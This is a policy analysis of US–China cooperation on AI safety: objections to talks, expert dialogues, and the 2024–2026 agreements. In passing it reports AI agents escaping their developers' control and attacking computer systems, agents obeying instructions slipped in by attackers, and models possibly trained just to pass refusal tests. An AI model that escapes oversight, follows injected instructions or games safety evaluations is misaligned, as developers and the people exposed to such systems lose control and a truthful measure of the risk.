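The plan Leavy criticized would have slowed both countries, because Amodei wanted American companies to slow down while Washington cut China off from chips. It could still shrink the American lead if China got chips despite the controls, but Beijing plainly did not see the plan as a gift.

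### Only a bigger lead will bring Beijing to terms

In May 2026, Bessent said that China was interested in discussing limits because the United States was ahead in AI, and that it was "of utmost importance" to keep that lead, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In September he opened a statement about the coming talks by saying that the United States remained the leader in AI. Anthropic also expects safety talks to go best if the United States is far ahead.

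This argument has some merit, because countries rarely give up an advantage to a rival that has nothing to offer them or threaten them with. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks about such weapons. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived in 1983, but they returned and signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

But NATO made the offer without waiting for victory. The argument's weak point is its claim that a bigger lead has to come first. The two governments agreed on a warning channel in September 2026, when the American lead was about six months, so some agreements don't need a larger one. Supporters of this view also don't usually say how large a lead would be enough. Without a figure, an official can always reject negotiation by saying that the lead is still too small, or that it is large enough to make negotiation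 unnecessary.

There is also little time to build a larger lead before negotiating. If new chip controls cut China's progress to half the American speed tomorrow, the lead would still take a year to grow from six months to twelve. That would be December 2027, about when the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human AI researchers. A government that waited for a 12-month lead would therefore be negotiating during the most dangerous period, or after it.

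A growing American lead may also make China less willing to compromise. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive step looks like aggression to another. Chinese leaders could respond to American pressure by negotiating, but they could equally spend heavily on a crash programme. The chip controls seem to have had some of both effects, since China joined the talks and also made self-reliance a national priority.

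Goldstein and Salib would instead use American strength to get a deal. They want Washington to use "the threat of throttling" to push China towards limits that bind both countries. China would have a reason to sign because it would not have to accept permanent defeat. Washington would have to be ready to ease the pressure if China complied, which many supporters of racing would refuse to do.

### Chinese models are themselves the danger

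Remler spends most of *Red Lines* on this argument. Anyone can download the best Chinese models, and Americans cannot monitor or switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. He expects hackers from Russia, Iran and North Korea to benefit, along with criminals and terrorists. In US government tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to obey instructions that an attacker had slipped into their work.

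Remler's most alarming figures show Chinese models refusing far fewer harmful biology questions after several companies moved in 2025 to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On one set of questions, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's. Remler found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing a model for biological risks, although several of the companies had signed international promises to prevent such misuse.

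Some of the dangers he describes are political. US government testers asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points appeared in the answers. DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese, and an updated version scored 25.7% four months later. American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. No safety agreement would change this, because Chinese law requires it.

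Many of these tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply remove its safeguards, so a Chinese promise to add better safeguards would achieve little by itself. The two governments would have to agree on which models are too dangerous to publish. That would be a large concession for China, since free models are one of the main ways it wins foreign users.

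Remler's evidence, however, counts against racing. He wants Americans to judge Chinese models by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are". A terrorist with a capable Chinese model is just as dangerous when an American company has a better one. Remler accepts this. He writes that a wider gap would reduce some risks but eliminate none, and he thinks "winning the AI race" is a poor way to describe the goal.

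His solution is to test every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, share the results with allies and tighten export controls. Americans would learn from the tests what they faced, and the controls might delay the next model, but neither would take back a model that people had already downloaded. Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, so the United States has to persuade or pressure it to do so.

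One small sign that outside testing works is that the companies' refusal rates recovered after public tests exposed the collapse. Remler suspects that the companies merely trained their models to pass those tests. That is quite possible, and it is a reason for testers to keep some questions secret. But the recovery shows that Chinese developers care how their models score. Bessent said he expected the September talks to cover both open and closed models. In November he said the two sides would compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

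### A deal between two countries leaves out everyone else

If Washington and Beijing stopped, a third country or companies might carry on. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refuses to join a slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the planned warning system has no role for private companies, although they build the models and would usually be first to know about an accident.

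If the agreement is about training new models, a deal between the United States and China would cover most of what matters. Those two countries make the most powerful models, very few suppliers make the chips, and a third country would need years and a great deal of help to replace either country. The deal might also spread. The consultant George Chen told Sedensky that the warning system "sets a precedent that other countries may follow".

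Leaving other countries and companies out of the agreement matters more the longer a halt lasts, because better algorithms would eventually let smaller ones do the same work with fewer chips. It matters immediately for misuse, since criminals can already download capable models. But the two governments share an interest in preventing misuse, because neither country gains if terrorists get the most powerful models. The protocol they discussed in Beijing in May was meant to keep those models away from non-state groups.

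### What the objections rule out

Most of the seven objections apply only to certain proposals, so treating them as one case against cooperation in general makes them look stronger than they are.

| Objection | Against warnings and shared testing? | Against a slowdown or halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing breaks agreements | Hardly, because little is lost if it does | Yes, wherever inspectors would miss a violation |
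| Talks help China catch up | Only if they give away secrets or chips | Yes, if China demands chips in return |
| Safety language is tactical | Hardly | Yes, for promises nobody can check |
| A pause helps the side behind | No | Only if it is one-sided |
| A bigger lead must come first | No, since the two sides have already agreed on warnings | It is a reason to apply pressure, but a poor reason to wait |
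| Chinese models are the danger | No, it is a reason for both | Against a halt that ignores models already published |
| Others are left out | No | Against a long halt that others don't join |

None of the objections rules out every agreement. Distrust comes closest, and it rules out any serious limit that relies on good faith. But it doesn't rule out a warning channel, which is more likely to fail because one side doesn't answer than because one side cheats. In 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

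A halt is much more exposed. It needs an honest partner or very good inspections, and at present it has neither.

Nearly all the objections are compatible with talking to China while keeping the chip controls. Only the strict versions of two objections rule this out, by holding that talks are harmful in themselves or that talks must wait for a bigger US lead. Bessent doesn't hold either view. Washington tightened the controls this autumn while he was negotiating, and he argues that the two countries can compete while managing shared risks together.

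### Why Chinese analysts distrust Washington

The same combination looks like bad faith to Beijing. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", treating a company chief's blog post almost as if it were government policy. Liu Shaoshan, a director of embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, explained why that might be reasonable. He argued that once Americans say AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, a company like Anthropic becomes "strategic infrastructure". On this view, a safety proposal from Anthropic is a move by the American side.

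Several Chinese complaints resemble American ones. Remler thinks Beijing uses the word "safety" to extend political control, while many Chinese commentators think Americans use it to contain China. Bessent's side complains that China escalated during the trade truce, and in July He Lifeng voiced "serious concern" to Bessent about recent American measures against China. Chen says China sees the main problem in AI as Washington's "zero sum" mindset, in which the aim is always to widen the gap.

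A Chinese sceptic could also question whether the United States keeps its word. Besides leaving the INF Treaty, it left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. A promise from one president may not bind the next. In September Trump agreed to the warning system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing could fairly conclude that he would accept limits on China more readily than limits on the United States.

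These suspicions are less of an obstacle to small agreements, which require neither side to give up much, than to a slowdown. China is unlikely to accept limits while the chip controls keep it in second place, so Washington would probably have to offer to ease them in return for compliance it could verify. Many supporters of racing fear that talks will lead to this concession.

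## Do scientist dialogues change what the two governments do?

Many of the limits that scientists want on AI came out of Track II dialogues between Western and Chinese experts, in which scientists, former officials and others talk without negotiating for their governments. (Official talks are Track I.) If these dialogues influence policy, they offer a way to make progress even while Washington and Beijing distrust each other. Their influence is hard to judge because the experts mostly meet in private and governments seldom say where an idea came from.

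### How a Track II dialogue is supposed to work

Officials rarely have time for a 100-hour discussion or a 50-page study of every problem. R. David Edelman, a former American official, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that they rely on outside experts for that work. Governments can also deny any connection with what the experts propose, so the experts can try out ideas that an official could not safely raise.

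An idea is supposed to reach a leader in roughly four steps:

1. The two sides agree on what their words mean, or at least find out where they differ.
2. They meet often enough to trust one another and know whom to call.
3. They write down a principle that both governments might accept.
4. Participants who advise their governments pass it on.

The leaders then decide whether to use it. Bunn (2025), a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, notes that officials on both sides need the political cover of a decision from the top before they can make progress. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks this matters a great deal in China, where talks need a "green light from the top".

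Like joint research, the meetings could leak dangerous knowledge, and IAPS warns that experts might also reveal how advanced their own country's systems are.

### Who meets whom

A nonprofit called the Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which produced the scientists' red lines. Besides the dialogues' founders, participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and three well-connected Chinese experts: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance; and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A few people from AI companies have also signed statements, including the head of Z.ai and a researcher at Anthropic.

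The scientists spent the second day of their March 2024 meeting in Beijing with senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement, says that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. It doesn't name the officials, and hosts can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai in July 2025. In Venice they presented their statement to policymakers including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. There is no public record of a similar meeting between the scientists and senior American officials, and none of the group's five meetings took place in the United States.

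The other main dialogue, on military AI, is between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu founded. Participants recount in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States* (2025) that Brookings researchers approached the Tsinghua centre at a forum in July 2019, and the first round followed in October. By January 2025 the two teams had met 11 times, in third countries or online. Hass and Kahl's article *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, as the funders.

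For the first few years the teams published nothing. Each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. These mattered because a country may cut corners to keep up if it thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers. The two sides also played war games in mixed teams. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, made sure nobody could tell whether the AI that caused an accident was American or Chinese.

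The teams kept finding that they used the same terms differently, so they wrote a glossary, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said the teams learned where their views of the risks diverged by discussing phrases such as "meaningful human control." The five original nuclear powers took ten years to agree on a similar glossary of nuclear terms.

They remained further apart on AGI. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said in January 2025 that current methods would not lead to AGI. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, replied that some Chinese scientists strongly disagreed.

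Both dialogues were active in 2026. The IDAIS scientists met in London in April, and that summer Edelman and Xiao described the Brookings–Tsinghua talks together at a UN conference in Geneva. In September, Bengio addressed the UN Security Council about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, planned to hold a third round of US–China talks on preventing nuclear accidents in Beijing around October (NTI (2026)).

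### The trail in Beijing

The clearest sign of influence is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts launched in Paris in February 2025. They call it China's counterpart to the government institutes that study AI safety in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, traces the association's origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

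They single out Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as its builders. All four had signed IDAIS statements, but they also had their own routes to the leadership. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and Xi had sent Yao a letter of praise.

The idea of a Chinese safety institute became public in June 2024 at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the scientists' Beijing dialogue three months earlier. After remarks by Max Tegmark, several Chinese panellists spoke in favour of creating one. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute. The government did not have to choose between them, because CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions.

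The wording of CnAISDA's launch document also suggests a link to the dialogues. It calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might cause a catastrophe. The IDAIS scientists had proposed early-warning thresholds in Venice five months before. The Chinese version of the document is vaguer: it calls for early warning about such systems but leaves out the word "thresholds".

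This is good evidence that the dialogues helped, but Singer and colleagues give at least as much credit to an official summit. In November 2023 Britain invited China to Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced the institutes that the Chinese experts later wanted to match. The experts' concern is also older than the dialogues. In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, a government advisory committee chaired by Xue published ethical norms saying AI must always remain under human control. The experts therefore probably had the idea already, and the dialogues gave them foreign allies, a shared vocabulary and more standing at home.

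There is less evidence that the dialogues influenced the party leadership. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the party's economic and social programme, called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It listed this alongside measures on pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests that the party took the danger seriously. But the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", not loss of control. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think that the CnAISDA group may have influenced this, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

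Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed safety commitments that resemble those from the 2024 Seoul summit. That summit was also an official meeting, so the commitments are weak evidence that Track II dialogues have influence.

The dialogues' influence is least visible in binding rules, since China's mostly govern what chatbots say. In mid-2025 CnAISDA tested no models and seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and about $68 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. This fits the Carnegie study's judgement that the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in international meetings.

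Singer convenes Track II dialogues himself, according to his biography on the Carnegie page for his and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so he has some reason to think they matter. He still writes frankly about CnAISDA's weaknesses in his study.

### The trail in Washington

No comparable evidence links the dialogues to an American institution. At Bletchley Park, the United States announced its own safety institute in the same week as the first IDAIS meeting, too soon for the meeting to have inspired it.

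The American participants in the Brookings talks know the government well. Colin Kahl, who leads their team, was the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, and his colleague Ryan Hass has organised a state visit by Xi. But they are former officials, and a change of president can make such contacts much less useful.

Even under Biden, officials seem to have made little use of the experts' work. In April 2024, Hass and Kahl published their article on laying the groundwork for official talks, and the two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva the next month. PBS reported that American officials complained about China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials about American restrictions. Hass later called the American effort "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for, which is the kind of confusion a Track II dialogue is supposed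 to prevent.

Talking to Chinese scientists can also be politically damaging in Washington. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol on the danger that AI could escape human control. His guests were Tegmark and David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, and Xue and Zeng joined from China. Tegmark, Xue and Zeng had all signed IDAIS statements.

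Zeng said that there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence safe, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which the two countries could work together on safety technology, common standards and risk monitoring, according to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account from Xue's institute.

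The backlash began before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" (Domino Theory). Fox News pointed out that the Communist Party funds Tsinghua and that Xue chairs a committee backed by a Chinese ministry. A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026).

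Fox was right about Xue's connections, but they are also why he is worth talking to. A Chinese scientist with no links to the state would alarm fewer Americans but be much less likely to change Chinese policy.

About two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, and Bessent listed talks on AI among the summit's three most important achievements. So Bessent's objection was to Sanders discussing AI with China, and to a discussion that might lead to tighter regulation at home, rather than to such talks in general. Nothing suggests that the panel helped bring about the agreement. Sanders went on to co-sponsor a bill to ban superintelligence, but he was already worried about AI when he invited the scientists.

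Some former officials now make a more hawkish case for talks, arguing that Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities by discussing safety (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade the Trump administration more than appeals to a common danger would, though Beijing could see it as a good reason to say less.

### Did unofficial talks lead to the nuclear understanding?

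On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said this, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). Supporters of Track II dialogues often treat the agreement as the dialogues' greatest success.

Kahl said two months later that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had found they agreed on this principle, and that they were proud the presidents had endorsed it. He did not say that the presidents acted because of the talks. Andrew Forrest, the mining billionaire behind the Minderoo Foundation, did make a causal claim, tracing the progress on nuclear weapons to the glossary, but he paid for the talks and had no part in the official negotiations. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, instead credits the official Geneva meeting.

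| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua talks begin |
| October 2022 | The Pentagon publishes a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" on nuclear use |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
| May 2024 | The official talks take place in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary comes out |
| October 2024 | The White House restricts AI's role in nuclear decisions in a national security memo |
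| November 2024 | Biden and Xi announce the understanding in Lima |

The order of events fits Kahl's account. The experts discussed AI and nuclear weapons in some of their first scenarios, years before the presidents did. But the principle was also official American policy by 2022, and Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office when that policy came out. The experts could have got the idea from the government, rather than the other way round.

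The glossary can't have been the source, because the principle was already under discussion a year before Lima. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that nuclear command could be a key point of agreement at the November 2023 summit, and some Chinese media expected a joint declaration there. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* notes that this didn't happen. The two governments therefore already had the idea in 2023, but Beijing had not consented to it.

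Several things could have changed Beijing's mind in the following year. The official talks gave the two governments a place to discuss the wording. Russia's nuclear threats had unsettled China, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The Lima meeting was probably Biden's last with Xi, which gave both sides a deadline. GZERO Media describes months of Chinese resistance to any nuclear talks, and a short statement on AI may have been an easy way to look cooperative without discussing China's growing arsenal. Beijing also gave up very little by accepting the principle, because no leader wants to let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war.

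The unofficial talks may have helped too, perhaps by assuring Chinese experts that the phrase "human control" was not a trap. A separate group of American and Chinese experts held similar talks in Thailand at about the time of the official talks in Geneva (DefenseScoop, 2024).

The order of events is weak evidence that the talks mattered, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that the understanding depended on the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. If it did, the experts must have discussed the principle first. If it didn't, there was still perhaps an 80% chance that they would have discussed it, since any long dialogue on military AI is likely to reach nuclear weapons. Learning that they did discuss it should therefore raise your estimate only to about 35%. A White House memo crediting the talks would be much better evidence. If such a memo were ten times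 as likely to exist when the talks mattered as when they didn't, finding one would raise your estimate from 30% to about 81%.

Even if the talks deserve all the credit for the understanding, it is weak evidence that scientists could persuade the two governments to slow AGI development. The understanding limits how armies use AI, and neither country gave up anything it wanted.

The channel for reporting AI incidents that the governments agreed on in September 2026 raises the same problem. Xiao had proposed communication mechanisms for such incidents in May, and she pointed to the growing number of incidents in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). But officials could easily have thought of the channel themselves, because AI agents had by then attacked real computer systems, and governments have set up hotlines for other dangers since the 1960s.

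### What Pugwash achieved

Supporters of the AI dialogues often compare them with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels presents IDAIS as a similarly urgent exchange.

The Cold War comparison suggests that scientists' ideas can reach national leaders, even if they don't always become policy. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested using sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy and offered to accept three of them on Soviet soil. But the treaty the two countries signed in 1963 still allowed underground tests, so it didn't need the stations.

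Pugwash also had advantages that the AI dialogues lack. Many of its scientists had worked on weapons for their governments, which owned all the bombs. Companies build the most advanced AI, so an agreement between professors and former diplomats excludes most of the people who would have to carry it out. Pugwash also had time to work slowly. American scientists began telling their Soviet colleagues in the early 1960s that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and the two governments limited such defences only in 1972. Few people who expect AGI soon think the AI dialogues have ten years.

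### How strong is the evidence?

| | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | Strong. The scientists met senior officials at least twice, and some participants advise the government | Moderate. Many participants are former officials, but few have obvious influence with Trump |
| Shared language | Strong among experts and in CnAISDA's launch document, weaker in party texts | Strong among experts, but hard to find in official texts |
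| Changed policy | Moderate for the creation of CnAISDA, weak for party texts, and none for binding rules | Weak for the nuclear understanding and the incident channel, and none for rules on American developers |

The difference between the two governments probably has more to do with politics than with the quality of the dialogues. Chinese leaders expect well-connected academics to bring them ideas from abroad, while an American politician who publicly brings in ideas from abroad risks an attack from the Treasury secretary.

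Brookings and Tsinghua could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing their early memos and the date on which they first discussed human control of nuclear weapons. If they discussed it before October 2022, that would at least show that the experts didn't simply borrow the idea from the Pentagon.

The White House briefing papers for Lima, drafts of the statement, and any record of Kahl or Hass briefing officials would be more useful. The public can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, though classified papers may stay closed much longer. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, could say sooner what persuaded China to accept a sentence in 2024 that it had not accepted in 2023.

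Evidence from China would be the most valuable, but it is also the least likely to become public. Chinese research centres send internal reports to the leadership, and leaders sometimes write instructions on them. A report from Fu's centre recommending the nuclear principle, with a note from Xi telling the foreign ministry to pursue it, would come close to proving the claim. For CnAISDA, the application its founders sent to the government would show whether they argued from the risk of catastrophe or from China's need for a say in international discussions.

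## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold official talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, and to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials say the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 on unspecified guardrails and on human involvement in military decisions. Neither government has publicly accepted any limit on how capable its AI may become or how fast it may improve.

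### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a way to manage security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seems to have seen it mainly as a way to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks. Its science and industry ministries, economic planners and internet regulator took part in supporting roles. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no more official talks on AI for over two years.

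The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came six months after Geneva. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls it the most significant advance from talks with otherwise modest results. It is also the best-documented agreement, because both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

The agreement on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either military may still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, so a president with only a few minutes to act on a computer's warning would still count as being in control. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to see how much its leaders rely on AI. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard noted in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

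### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi revived the AI talks when they met in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this first, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI. The ministry's statement, on gov.cn, gave no date or agenda. Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything on AI at the summit.

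Officials took four months to meet. By then, Bessent was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry described them as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the Geneva talks.

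Afterwards Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline, and would meet again in Shenzhen in November. They wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). The Biden administration had sent security officials to Geneva, whereas Trump assigned the AI talks to the officials who negotiate over tariffs and farm goods. These officials have better access to both presidents, but they now have to split their time between AI and trade.

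Trump lowered expectations before his summit with Xi four days later. He wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But China's position was not quite what Trump said it was. At the White House that same day, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

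The summit nevertheless produced the most concrete agreements so far. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late on 25 September, and Berkowitz (2026) summarises its section on AI in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*:

- The two countries would create an SI Dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, with the next meeting by November.
- They would set up a channel for communicating about SI incidents.
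- They would both call AI "super intelligence".

Both governments confirmed the incident channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

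### What China wanted to discuss next

The best public guide to the Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told it that the September talks had been too short for details, which the two sides would take up in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints the post, which lists three subjects:

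1. **Grading risks.** The two sides would decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
2. **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.
3. **Involving other countries.** They would discuss AI within a broader framework in which more countries have a say.

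The item on reporting is more demanding than anything the White House has announced. Under the American description, a government could choose not to use the channel. The Chinese post calls for consequences if a government fails to report, because without reports nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing. A social media post is not a negotiating position, but if Beijing does propose this, Washington will have to decide whether it would report an American company's accident to China within, say, 24 hours.

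The third item is likely to cause more trouble. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His position allows a deal between two countries, but not the wider framework the post describes.

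### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the same day. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" but does not define them, so the term could cover anything from a ban on AI that designs weapons to a request that companies test their products.

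The next day, Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. He said one of the trip's major achievements was an agreement on military AI, but he described it in different ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

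Armies developing drones that pick their own targets would have to give up a great deal under the broadest of these versions and almost nothing under the narrowest. Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of such drones then chooses what to hit. The narrowest version allows this because a human launched the operation. The broadest forbids it because the drones made military decisions that no human took part in.

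The Chinese account of the meeting contains neither agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a text from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xi may well have agreed with Trump about guardrails and military decisions, since both fit what he said, but China does not commit itself to either in that text.

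Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. In one of its four short points, they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI, although it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima principle, which Russia has not joined.

The table compares what the two sides published or said about the 2026 meetings.

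| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | Xinhua still says "artificial intelligence", except when reporting Trump's words |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Guardrails | Trump says the leaders agreed they were good | Xi called for coordination on risks, with no mention of guardrails |
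| Military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed to involve humans | Not in Xinhua's account |

The disagreement over the name matters because any rules the two governments wrote together would have to specify whether "super intelligence" includes ordinary chatbots.

### Did the SI Dialogue meet in November?

Nobody seems to have published a report, attendance list or results from a separate November session. On 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to discuss ways to keep human judgement in command of AI. The governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the session, or officials may have met there privately.

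On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next session as set for that month. This is weak evidence that the session had not yet taken place, because the description appeared in a caption to an article by Abiri, the law professor who coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice".

It matters whether the officials met, because the Geneva dialogue ended after one meeting. The September talks show that the Trump administration can also hold one meeting. A second meeting with an agenda and named participants would be better evidence that the SI Dialogue is a working institution, and both governments could announce it without revealing any secrets.

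### What do the agreements require?

None of the agreements appears to be legally binding, based on the public record. They are not treaties, which in the United States need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and they include no penalties. Most are also vague about what each side has to do.

| Agreement | Is it defined? | Does it have staff? | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Partly: it covers the decision, but not AI that gives advice | None announced | Hardly |
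| Official talks on AI (May 2026) | No agenda at first | Bessent and He lead them | Yes, because talks either happen or don't |
| SI Dialogue (September 2026) | Only as "risks and benefits" | No public list of members | Yes, if the governments announce its meetings |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | No public definition of an incident | No office announced | Only if outsiders learn of an incident some other way |
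| Guardrails (November 2026) | No | None announced | No |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent gave several versions | None announced | Hardly |

The two governments have been more precise about coal than about AI. At the September summit, China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to the White House (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Anyone with access to customs records will be able to check whether it does. But Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear what kind of AI incident would justify using the new channel.

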